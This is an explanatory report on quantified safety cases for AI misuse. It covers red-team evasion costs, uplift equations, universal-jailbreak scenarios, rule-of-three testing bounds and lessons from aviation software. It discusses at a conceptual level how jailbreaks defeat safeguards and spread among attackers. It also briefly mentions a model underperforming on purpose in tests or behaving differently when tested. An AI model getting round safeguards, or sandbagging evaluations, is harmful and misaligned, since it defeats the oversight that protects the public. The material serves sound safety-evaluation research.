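# Quantified safety arguments for AI misuse: what they can show and where they are weakest

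## What it means to put a number on misuse risk

A quantified safety argument for AI misuse is an attempt to show with numbers that the harm people could do with an AI system stays below a stated level. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. Most of the published work concerns computer attacks and biological weapons. Biased answers, accidents and systems that act against their developers' wishes need separate arguments.

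A company needs such an argument when it decides whether to release a new model to the public. Its evidence includes test scores, logs of people trying to trick the model, and the opinions of specialists. None of these measure harm directly, so someone has to convert them into an estimate of harm.

### A hosted assistant and its safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that makes a convenient running example. A company runs the model on its own servers and people use it through accounts, so every request passes through the company's systems and users never have a copy of the model. The company has trained the model to refuse requests that might help with large-scale harm. One classifier (a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless) checks each request, and another checks each answer.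 Users must prove their identity to open an account. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The company also pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on whatever has turned up.

These measures are safeguards, which keep users from getting harmful help from the model. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sorts safeguards into three types. System safeguards, such as the refusals and the classifiers, stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, stop dangerous people from getting access. Maintenance safeguards, such as the daily retraining, keep the other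 safeguards effective as attackers learn.

A jailbreak is a way of making a request that gets the model to answer when it should have refused. Many jailbreaks work on one question but fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Until the company patches it, anyone who has it can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

No safeguard is likely to stop every attacker. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda, cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. It is therefore more useful to measure how hard safeguards are to get past. Developers can measure this with a red team, a group of people they pay or reward to get past the safeguards before attackers do. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, each red-teamer works through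 a set of harmful requests written by specialists, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. The result is an evasion cost, the time or money an attacker must spend to get a given number of answers.

Whether the difficulty of jailbreaking an assistant matters depends on uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with the assistant over what the same person could achieve without it. Someone who could have found the answer in a library gains little from a jailbreak. Estimating misuse risk also requires a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. Clymer and colleagues restrict theirs to novice actors, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and count an attempt only if the person works at it for more than two weeks. Their calculation therefore excludes well-funded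 laboratories with trained staff.

### The claim that the number has to support

A developer can set all this out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the format's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and others adopted it later.

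The top-level claim in the hosted assistant's safety case is that, with safeguards in place, the assistant does not raise expected yearly harm above a threshold T, which can be measured in deaths or dollars.

"Expected" harm is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people comes to ten expected deaths a year, the same as ten certain deaths a year. Many people would not consider these equivalent, but a threshold on expected harm does not distinguish between them. "Raise" means that the developer counts only the added risk, which is expected yearly harm with the assistant deployed minus expected yearly harm without it. Criminals attacked hospitals' computers before chatbots existed, so some of that harm would happen without the assistant.

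Clymer and colleagues rest this claim on three others: the assistant adds risk only by helping novices along one specified route; the safeguards and the company's promise to fix new holes within a month keep the risk from that route below T; and the safeguards stay in place as long as the company offers the assistant. The argument depends heavily on the first claim, because the total leaves out harm from any other route, however carefully the company measures everything else.

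### When inability runs out

A much simpler way to argue that an assistant is safe is to show that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. This is called an inability argument. UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* sets one out for cyberattacks. The developer divides the risk into combinations of attacker, method and target, then tests the model on tasks that represent the easiest combinations. If the model fails at these, it would very likely fail at the harder ones. The argument doesn't depend on safeguards or on how patient attackers are, because jailbreaking an incapable model gives them nothing useful.

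This argument weakens as models improve. UK AISI explains that as scores approach the danger level, it matters more whether the tests track real-world ability, whether the danger level is set correctly, and whether the model might be underperforming on purpose. Once the model without its safeguards gives attackers meaningful uplift, the argument no longer applies. Clymer and colleagues start with a model that has reached that point.

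According to Singapore AISI, multiple developers report that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" level of biological misuse risk, and some report the same for computer attacks. These developers can't base the case for release on an inability argument, which only requires evidence about what the model can do. They need a safeguard argument, which requires evidence that the company's defences hold up against people who adapt to them. Its conclusion can stop being true when somebody posts a new jailbreak. It also depends on how the model is hosted, because if anyone can download and modify the model, the developer can't ban accounts and users can switch off any classifier.

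Safeguard arguments still rely partly on claims about what a model cannot do. The example case assumes that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm without a human attacker. This was easy to accept in 2025, but Singapore AISI now describes frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as increasingly capable of carrying out computer attacks autonomously. A developer who relies on this assumption today has to argue for it.

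A developer might also leave the model unchanged and strengthen defenses outside it. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the example of hardening critical infrastructure against attack, which makes a successful jailbreak less useful.

### Taking the number apart

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write expected harm for one route as a product of three factors:

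expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The developer calculates this with and without the assistant for each route in the threat model, then adds up the differences. As an invented example, suppose that T is $50 million a year and a successful attack does $2 billion of damage.

| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected yearly harm | Added risk |
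|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 50 | 1.0 in 1,000 | $100 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 50 | 3.0 in 1,000 | $300 million | $200 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 50 | 1.2 in 1,000 | $120 million | $20 million |
| Assistant with safeguards, and more people try | 75 | 1.2 in 1,000 | $180 million | $80 million |

The safeguards work equally well in the last two rows, but the company passes in only one of them because of a fact about the public that no red team could have discovered.

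Each factor draws on different evidence. Estimates of the number of attempts rely on the record of past attacks, whatever intelligence services know, and experts' guesses. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) split this number into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a proposal from the organisation SaferAI. There are almost no biological weapons attacks on record, but they point out that the lack of recent ones at least sets an upper limit on the estimate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their systems can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the information about malicious actors.

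Most of the experimental work goes into estimating the probability of success. Capability tests inform this estimate, as do trials that compare people working with and without an AI system. Red-team results also contribute through the uplift model, which calculates added risk from the effort needed to evade safeguards and estimates about attackers. An attack usually has several steps that must all succeed, so its overall probability is the product of the probabilities of each step. Experts have to estimate many of these because nobody has measured them.

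Analysts estimate harm per success from damage records where they exist and from modelling where they don't. Estimates of the damage vary widely even for computer crime, which has relatively good records. Anterola and colleagues start their calculation from an estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The two figures measure different things, since the larger one is worldwide and includes spending on defence, but analysts still have to choose a starting figure, and their choice affects the final risk estimate.

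Anterola and colleagues also rate how well sourced each of their inputs is. The sourcing is strongest for total damage from computer crime and weakest for how much the risk depends on whether the company offers the model to everyone, to vetted customers or as a free download. That weakness matters because access is one of the things a company can control. They apply the same method to biological risk but give no number because they find the evidence too thin.

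The factors also affect one another. If an assistant makes success more likely, more people may decide to try, as in the last row of the table. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this link but leave it out of their model for computational reasons. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year.

### Three questions to ask of any such figure

Suppose the company announces an added risk of $20 million a year. We can ask whether the estimate is right, how much confidence it deserves, and whether $20 million is acceptable. People who argue about AI risk figures often switch between these questions without saying so.

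A risk estimate in a safety case mainly needs to avoid being too low. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a conservative estimate, chosen so that any error overstates the risk, and they specify red-teamers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for. However, Singapore AISI notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. A developer who needs an upper bound cannot get it from test results alone and has to make assumptions about how the testers compare with real attackers.

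Confidence in a risk estimate is separate from the estimate itself, though it can also be expressed as a percentage. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine. Her record shows that such predictions fail one time in twenty, so she has 95 percent confidence in the forecast, a figure that describes her method and reasons rather than tomorrow's weather. Similarly, a company might state that there is at most a 1 percent chance of damage above some figure, and an outsider might still have at most 50 percent confidence in the argument for that statement.

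It is hard to have high confidence in an argument with many parts. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case about computer attacks and calculated that 95 percent confidence in the whole fragment would require 99.3 percent confidence in every component. Their calculation treats the components as independent and requires all of them to hold, and a case with several separate lines of support for the same claim might do better. Still, a full safety case has far more than seven components, and some of them are judgements about what unknown people will do in the next year.

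Whether $20 million is acceptable depends on where T is set, which no experiment can determine. According to Koessler and colleagues, that choice depends partly on the value of a human life, the weight given to future generations, and how cautious to be when little is known. Other industries have made such choices. American aviation guidance, for example, allows a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Someone who thinks T is too high is disputing that choice rather than the red team's results, so better red-teaming will not persuade them.

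### Why bother with numbers, and why distrust them

Proponents first make the practical argument that quantifying risk makes safeguard tests easier to interpret. These tests have produced what Clymer and colleagues call a patchwork of evidence, and it is hard to judge whether, say, 40 hours is a long time for an expert to take to find a jailbreak. A company can use a model of attackers to translate the 40 hours into a change in expected harm, then compare that with a limit it set beforehand. Setting the limit first matters to Koessler and colleagues because a company that looks at the risk before picking its limit will be tempted to find the risk acceptable.

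Numbers also make it easier to tell when a forecast is wrong. Murray and colleagues compare a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage, which almost any outcome would fit, with a forecast of a tenfold increase, which a year with no increase would be strong evidence against. When two experts give different figures for the same step, everyone can see where they disagree and whether it changes the answer. The table above is useful in this way even though its figures are made up, because it shows that someone should investigate the 50.

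*Dark Speculation* (2025) concedes that nobody can list all the harmful events that advanced AI might cause, but argues that firms or regulators will inevitably have to quantify the risk.

Sceptics point out that the same 50 is a guess, though it looks like a measurement. If the true figure were 150, the safeguarded assistant's added risk would be $60 million and the company would fail its own test. Koessler and colleagues, who generally favour risk thresholds, warn that companies can exploit this looseness to get the results they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". The result can mislead even when a company acts in good faith, because a reader who sees "$20 million" in a summary can't tell which inputs came from a trial and which from opinion.

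Safety engineers have long used the term "paper safety" for a safety case that exists to rubber-stamp a decision. Adding a risk estimate to such a case would not fix it. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers could drift into paper safety because AI safety cases mostly rely on tests of a finished system, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering choices made throughout its design.

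The proponents concede much of this. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is better than no model. Developers also have options besides prose and a single figure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established risk standards also allow qualitative and semi-quantitative measures. A developer could also report the risk to the nearest factor of ten. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended that risk estimates inform release decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

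## The calculation that turns safeguard tests into a risk estimate

The developer of the hosted assistant has red-team results measured in hours and a risk threshold measured in deaths or dollars a year. Clymer and colleagues connect the two through the amount of time someone who wants to cause a disaster will spend on the project before giving up. Every hour this person spends looking for a way past the safeguards leaves less time for the rest of the project, so with good safeguards more people give up before they succeed.

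### The equations

The uplift model has seven inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the developer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Judgement of threat-model experts |
| D | Damage per successful attempt, in deaths or dollars | Judgement of threat-model experts |
| f(t) | How attempts divide up by the time t that people put into them | Judgement of threat-model experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no assistant | Judgement of threat-model experts |
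| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| Q | Requests per day that a novice would make to an assistant without safeguards | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| E(r) | Extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards | Safeguard tests |

Only E(r) comes from the red team. The expected yearly harm without the assistant is

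R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integral is a weighted average. For each length of attempt, the analyst multiplies the chance of success by the share of attempts that last that long, then adds up the results. The formula then multiplies this average by the number of attempts and the damage, as before.

At least one circulating copy of the paper prints p_pre in this formula where the definitions require p_none. This must be an error, because with p_pre the developer would be comparing a safeguarded assistant with an unsafeguarded one, and the added risk would be zero or less however bad the safeguards were.

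The formula for the safeguarded assistant has the same shape, and the added risk is the difference between the two:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

added risk = R_post − R_none

Nobody can measure p_post directly, because that would mean watching real attackers. Clymer and colleagues derive it from the curve for the unsafeguarded assistant:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r/Q is the time a novice needs to work through r requests without safeguards. With safeguards, the same requests take E(r) longer but give the novice the same chance of success. Suppose a novice would make three requests a day without safeguards, and getting each one past the safeguards takes an extra day. A month of work involves 90 requests, so the safeguards add 90 days, and the month of work takes four months.

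To work out E(r), the developer first scores the answers that red-teamers obtain on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unsafeguarded model's answer). The developer also tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, because real bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers may not use. If a new account takes five days to get, a tester who would have lost two accounts has ten days added to their recorded time.

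Finally, the developer fits a smooth curve to the results and extends it beyond the number of hours tested. Because this extrapolation is hard to do well, the paper recommends running the tests continuously, perhaps through an ongoing programme that rewards people for finding jailbreaks.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people. Most attempts last a month and a few last two years. The safeguards make progress four times slower, as they did for the novice with three requests a day.

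| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with assistant, no safeguards | Success with assistant and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 6 months | 15% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 24 months | 5% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| **Average chance of success** | | 0.065% | 0.88% | 0.13% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | 13 | 176 | 26 |
| **Added risk** | | – | 163 | 13 |

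An attacker who works for two years with the safeguarded assistant gets as far as one who works for six months with the unsafeguarded assistant, so each has a 2 percent chance of success. Overall, the safeguards remove about 92 percent of the added risk.

Attempts that last two years account for 20 of the 26 deaths expected with safeguards, but only one of the 20 attempts each year (5 percent) lasts that long. The risk estimate therefore depends more on the experts' guess about how many people are that determined than on anything they believe about the other 19 attempts.

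The number of requests an attacker needs also has a large effect. If novices needed one request a day instead of three, the same safeguards would only halve their speed, and the added risk would rise from 13 to about 60 deaths a year (using linear interpolation for the missing probabilities). Clymer and colleagues advise developers to choose a conservative upper bound for the number of useful requests per day. This suits the test of how quickly the company patches jailbreaks, because a tester with a new jailbreak can collect more answers before the patch arrives. But in the equation for p_post, a higher Q gives the attacker more obstacles to clear, which lowers the estimated risk, so a cautious developer needs a low figure there.

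The equation can also overstate how much safeguards reduce risk. If safeguards slowed progress tenfold, the equation would give about 7 expected deaths a year with the assistant, fewer than the 13 without it. But an attacker who found the assistant that frustrating would stop using it and work without it. The analyst should therefore use whichever of p_post and p_none is higher for each length of attempt.

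### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, each of which could make the risk estimate too low. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

| Assumption | How the estimate could be too low |
|---|---|
| Novices succeed only if they work for at least two weeks | Someone who already has most of what they need finishes in days |
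| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they start evenly over the year | The assistant attracts people who would not otherwise have tried |
| Attempts are independent of one another | Attackers share jailbreaks or learn from each other's failures |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | The assistant also makes attacks more damaging or keeps people from giving up |
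| Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They skip the requests that the safeguards block and find those answers elsewhere |
| Novices make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more | Someone with a new jailbreak collects months of answers in one night |

Some errors can also make the risk estimate too high. A warning that a ban is coming may scare a novice into quitting, and someone who can't get one vital answer may fail no matter how long they keep trying. The model treats both people as merely delayed.

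Time is a convenient basis for the model because red teams can measure it. But a and D have the same values in both risk formulas, so the model assumes the assistant doesn't change them. If its release raised the number of attempts in the worked example from 20 to 30, the safeguarded total would be 39 expected deaths and the added risk would double to 26. The same would happen if the assistant made each success 50% deadlier. The assistant might also lead people to keep trying for longer. If two of the 20 attackers lasted two years instead of one because it answered their questions and encouraged them, the added risk would be 33.

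Some evidence suggests that these other effects matter, at least for computer attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and lets AI change the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, estimated harm was higher when attackers had unrestricted access to the best AI systems of autumn 2025. No single factor explained the increase in every case, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The total number of attacks rose most for phishing and data theft.

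These results are weaker than they may sound, because human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine kinds of attack. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used a language model that played the part of security specialists. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Still, their model allows for the possibility that the other factors matter, which the uplift model excludes by assumption.

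The omission matters more for some kinds of harm than for others. In the cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues, AI increases the number of attacks and, for most types, their chance of success. They estimate that a highly capable model open to the public adds $67.9 billion a year in harm, about 73 percent of it from phishing, email fraud and common malware. They note that this split is a modelling choice, and that once AI systems run attacks by themselves, the number of attacks may depend on what the AI can do and hardly at all on how many criminals there are. A calculation based on the patience of a fixed group of people suits that situation badly and is a much better fit for a rare project that takes one person many months.

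### When attackers share a jailbreak

Expected deaths don't depend on the independence assumption, because averages add up the same way whether or not the attempts are linked. If twenty people each have a 0.13 percent chance of succeeding, the expected number of successes a year is 0.026, even if they all succeed or fail together.

The 0.13 percent figure applies to people who each have to find their own way past the safeguards. It can change if one of them posts a universal jailbreak, because the others can then copy it.

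In the worked example, a public universal jailbreak that lasts all year brings the added risk back up to 163 deaths. If there is a 10 percent chance of such a year, the expected added risk is

0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 163 = 28

Including the possibility of a jailbreak more than doubles the estimate, even though the safeguards work as well as before in nine years out of ten. With a threshold T of 20 deaths a year, the company passes if it ignores public jailbreaks and fails if it includes them. To pass with them included, it would have to show that the chance of a year-long public jailbreak is below about 5 percent. The years also differ widely from the average of 28, because the added risk in any year is either 13 or 163.

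A private jailbreak can also cause this problem. Suppose half of the attackers have one from a private forum, and the other half have none and need seven times as long as they would without safeguards. The average slowdown is still fourfold, but the first group effectively faces no safeguards, and the second does no better than it would without the assistant. The added risk is half of 163, or about 82 deaths a year, compared with 13 when everyone is slowed equally.

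Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random variable, which lets a developer account for differences between red-teamers. The developer should calculate the risk separately for each red-teamer's curve and then average the risks. Averaging the curves first would hide the people who get through the safeguards quickly, and they cause most of the harm.

### Simulating a sudden collapse

The paper's plan for new jailbreaks is to find and fix them before they can do much harm. The company commits to three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps testing after release, and its red team may look for jailbreaks on the internet and buy them on black markets, as an attacker could. If the company predicts from these tests that risk will exceed T, it corrects the deployment within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.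 UK AISI, which co-wrote the paper, describes the result as a continuous signal of risk that lets developers respond quickly.

A month is an arbitrary choice, as the paper says, and the company needs some reason to think it is short enough. Clymer and colleagues test it with a simulation:

1. The computer gives each attempt a random starting date.
2. Each attacker's chance of success rises slowly over time, following p_post.
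3. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards for everyone.
4. The computer finds the point on the faster curve, p_pre, where the chance of success equals what the attacker has already reached. The attacker carries on from there at the faster rate.
5. The computer adds up the expected successes for each day and converts them into a yearly rate of harm.

Averaged over many runs, the risk climbs after the jailbreak and then levels off. With the paper's settings, the risk takes three months to cross T, so a company that responds within one month has at least two months to spare.

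The climb is gradual because attacks take time. In the worked example, 160 of the 176 expected deaths with an unsafeguarded assistant come from attempts that last six months or more. Many of the people making those attempts are still far from finishing when the safeguards fail.

The three-month delay depends on the settings. The simulation also assumes that after the collapse, the assistant behaves exactly as if it had no safeguards. It assumes that an attacker's rate of progress depends only on their current chance of success and which assistant they are using, and that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because news of a working jailbreak might prompt someone to start.

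Another problem with comparing three months to one is that the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the company's month begins when it identifies the rising risk. If attackers share a jailbreak privately for ten weeks before the company notices, a response that takes the full month comes too late. Fixing the jailbreak also doesn't erase what people have already learned. If safeguards slow progress fourfold, a month of unrestricted access gives attackers as much progress as four months with the safeguards working.

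One error in the paper seems to overstate the risk. The printed pseudo-code counts an attacker's progress before the jailbreak twice, which would make the estimated risk rise too quickly.

### The tree of claims

The safety case arranges the argument as a tree, in which each claim is supported by the claims below it or by evidence. The top claim (C0) is that the assistant doesn't raise risk above T. The table lists the claims that need direct evidence, using the paper's numbering.

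| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| C1: The assistant can push risk above T only through one route | Expert assessment of capability tests |
| C2.1: The company corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | The company's own policies |
| C2.2.1.2: The test requests represent what attackers would ask for | **Expert assessment only** |
| C2.2.1.3: The safeguards in the test are a conservative stand-in for the real ones | A comparison of the two, plus an expert judgement that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day |
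| C2.2.1.4: Red-teamers are more capable than novices, well resourced and motivated | Rules on recruitment, pay and access |
| C2.2.1.5: The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that hidden misbehaviour is implausible |
| C2.2.2: The time penalty for bans is conservative | A separate red team, plus expert adjustment for illegal methods |
| C2.2.3: The uplift model's assumptions and inputs are conservative | **Expert assessment only** |
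| C2.2.4: The collapse simulation gives an upper bound on risk over the next month or more | **Expert assessment only** |
| C2.3: The estimate for the coming month is below T, and corrections keep it there | The definition of T |
| C3: The safeguards stay in place | The company's own policies, plus a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

Most of the experimental evidence supports C2.2.1 and C2.2.2, which concern how many hours it takes to get past the safeguards. C2.2.3, which covers converting those hours into deaths, is supported only by expert assessment, so doubling the size of the red team would not strengthen that step.

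The company in the paper is hypothetical, and "expert assessment" is partly a placeholder. A real developer would have to record who the experts were, what they looked at and why they reached their view. C1 has somewhat more support, because the experts there are interpreting test results.

For C2.1 and C3, the company's promises serve as evidence of what it will do. Clymer and colleagues suggest strengthening C2.1 by holding drills before release in which staff practise responding to a new vulnerability. If the company recorded how long those drills took, outsiders could check the record.

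### Where the method breaks down

The paper acknowledges that it can't handle some kinds of harm well, such as harm that needs only a few requests. Suppose an attacker needs three answers and the safeguards delay each one by a day. That adds three days to a project that may last two years, so the curve hardly changes. Even safeguards that are hard to get past would barely reduce the risk in this case.

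Another problem is that the policy of correcting the deployment within a month makes sense only if attackers need longer than that to turn a jailbreak into a disaster. If they could do it in days, the company would probably be too late. The paper leaves this case for future work.

Writing a representative set of test requests is also hard when there are many ways to cause a harm. A developer can instead test one harm that is especially easy to get help with, or especially close to innocent work. If testers can't get past the safeguards for that harm, they probably can't for the others, but the developer has to support this inference with evidence or expert judgement.

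Conservative choices help with uncertainty, but each one raises the risk estimate, and with enough of them the developer may have to hold back a safe model. Clymer and colleagues compare this to crying wolf and say the field still needs evaluations that are reliable without being so conservative.

They defend the calculation on the grounds that an uncertain model is better than none, but warn that the result should be treated with caution if the safety case depends heavily on the details of the uplift model. The worked example suggests that this defence succeeds when the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. The original estimate of added risk was 13 deaths a year, and plausible changes to the assumptions raised it to 26, 28, 33, 60 and 82. The company passes in every case if the threshold T is 100, but if T is 20 it passes only with the original assumptions, so the decision depends on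 which expert it believes.

Anterola and colleagues treat their own figures this way. Actual worldwide damage could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of their starting estimate to twice it, so they make a strong claim only about open public access to the most capable models, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year across the whole range. They also calculate that, to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. They offer this as a target for auditors and don't claim that any existing safeguards meet it. The safeguards in the worked example leave about 8 percent of the added risk, so they would fall well short of a target that strict.

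## What testing and argument can establish about rare harms

A long run of failed attacks can be evidence that an assistant is safe. Suppose the hosted assistant's red team makes 10,000 attempts to get dangerous help and all of them fail. The company still can't put the chance of success at zero, because a weakness that shows up once in 50,000 attempts would probably have gone unnoticed. But it can calculate how high the chance could be before 10,000 failures in a row would be implausible.

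### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and p never changes, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

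p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the chance of failure per attempt after 10,000 tests without a failure. If the true chance were higher than that, 10,000 tests would produce no failures less than one time in twenty.

The bound is weak for a product with many users. With no successes in 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.03 percent, and at that rate a million hostile attempts would produce 300 successes. The real number could be zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to tell. To lower the bound to one success per million attempts, the company would need three million tests without a success. If one attack succeeds during testing, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests.

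What the company counts as an attempt also matters. A program can send 10,000 requests overnight, but an attempt in the uplift model is a project that takes weeks or months. The company would need 3,000 projects, all of them failures, to show directly that fewer than one in 1,000 succeeds. Nobody will run that many, so the company has to estimate the success rate from requests, hours and expert judgement.

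### Attackers who learn

Misuse violates both assumptions behind the rule. Suppose the 10,000 attempts consist of 100 ideas in 100 variations each, and all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together. The company then has only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent. Real red-team attempts are probably less correlated than this, but not fully independent.

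The chance of success also changes from one attempt to the next. Attackers use each refusal to choose what to try next, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Once something works, they repeat it and may share it. The company might see no successes for months and then thousands in a week, instead of the steady low rate it would expect from the rule.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the same formula for flight-control programs and explains why a software failure can have a probability at all. A program doesn't wear out, and its output for any given input is either right or wrong. The randomness comes from the surroundings that supply the inputs. In an aircraft, those inputs don't depend on where the program's faults are, whereas an attacker looks for the faults.

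The assistant also changes, because the company retrains it every 24 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the one it removes. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Strictly speaking, the 10,000 clean tests apply only to the version tested, so after each retraining the company has to repeat them or argue that the new version is no worse.

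### Lessons from flight software

Engineers ran into these limits in aviation, where a critical program may be allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a program fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for a single failure:

| Copies running at once | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
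| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

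Progress in testing slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Jailbreaks may follow a similar pattern. If a bounty programme stops receiving reports, the easy jailbreaks may be gone while the obscure ones remain.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a period t₀ without failures. They found that the probability of surviving a further period t is

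t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore give even odds that the system will last at least as long again as it already has. By the same reasoning, after the red team's 10,000 failed attempts, there is a 50 percent chance that the next 10,000 will all fail, but only about a 1 percent chance that the next million will.

A good track record adds only limited evidence of safety. If a development method has worked n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance that it works next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company that has released five models without a disaster, that chance is 6/7, or about 86 percent. Even this estimate holds only if the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last.

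The lowest failure probability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for, and cheaper computers have lowered it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, therefore reject some later writers' reading of these results, that nobody can ever demonstrate a probability below about one in 10,000 or 100,000. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the program that marks the results is reliable. This applies to AI testing, where a classifier often decides which answers count as harmful. If the classifier always overlooks one kind of harmful answer, even a million tests would not detect it.

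Littlewood and Strigini also describe two opposite reactions to their work. Some engineers they respect want to stop using probabilities for design faults, arguing that asking for them invites self-delusion. Others argued that because a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can't be proved, software could be certified without such proof. Littlewood and Strigini still favour probabilities, partly because the calculation can reveal, before a system goes into use, that the grounds for confidence in it are weak. The people in charge can then hold the system back, release it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less demanding requirement.

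### Adding what people already believe

If tests alone can't support the claim, a company can combine them with other knowledge about the system, usually through Bayesian inference. An assessor writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p before testing, and updates it with the test results. But almost nobody can justify a complete prior. An engineer might be able to defend "I'm 90 percent sure that p is below one in 100,000" but not any particular way of spreading the remaining 10 percent over higher values.

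Conservative Bayesian inference lets the engineer state partial beliefs instead of a full prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the analyst considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the most pessimistic conclusion that any of them allows after the tests.

An invented example shows the benefit of this. The company has its 10,000 clean tests, and the belief in question is that p is at most one in 100,000.

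| Evidence | Expected successes per million attempts |
|---|---|
| 90% confidence in the belief, no tests (worst case) | 100,000 |
| Clean tests, with every value of p equally likely beforehand | 100 |
| Clean tests and 50% confidence in the belief (worst case) | 38 |
| Clean tests and 90% confidence in the belief (worst case) | 14 |

The belief is almost useless alone, because in the worst case the other 10 percent of the probability is assigned to an assistant that always gives in. The tests rule out that case, and combining them with the belief gives a lower estimate than the tests could give alone. But more clean tests would never bring the estimate below 10, because the stated belief is compatible with p being exactly one in 100,000.

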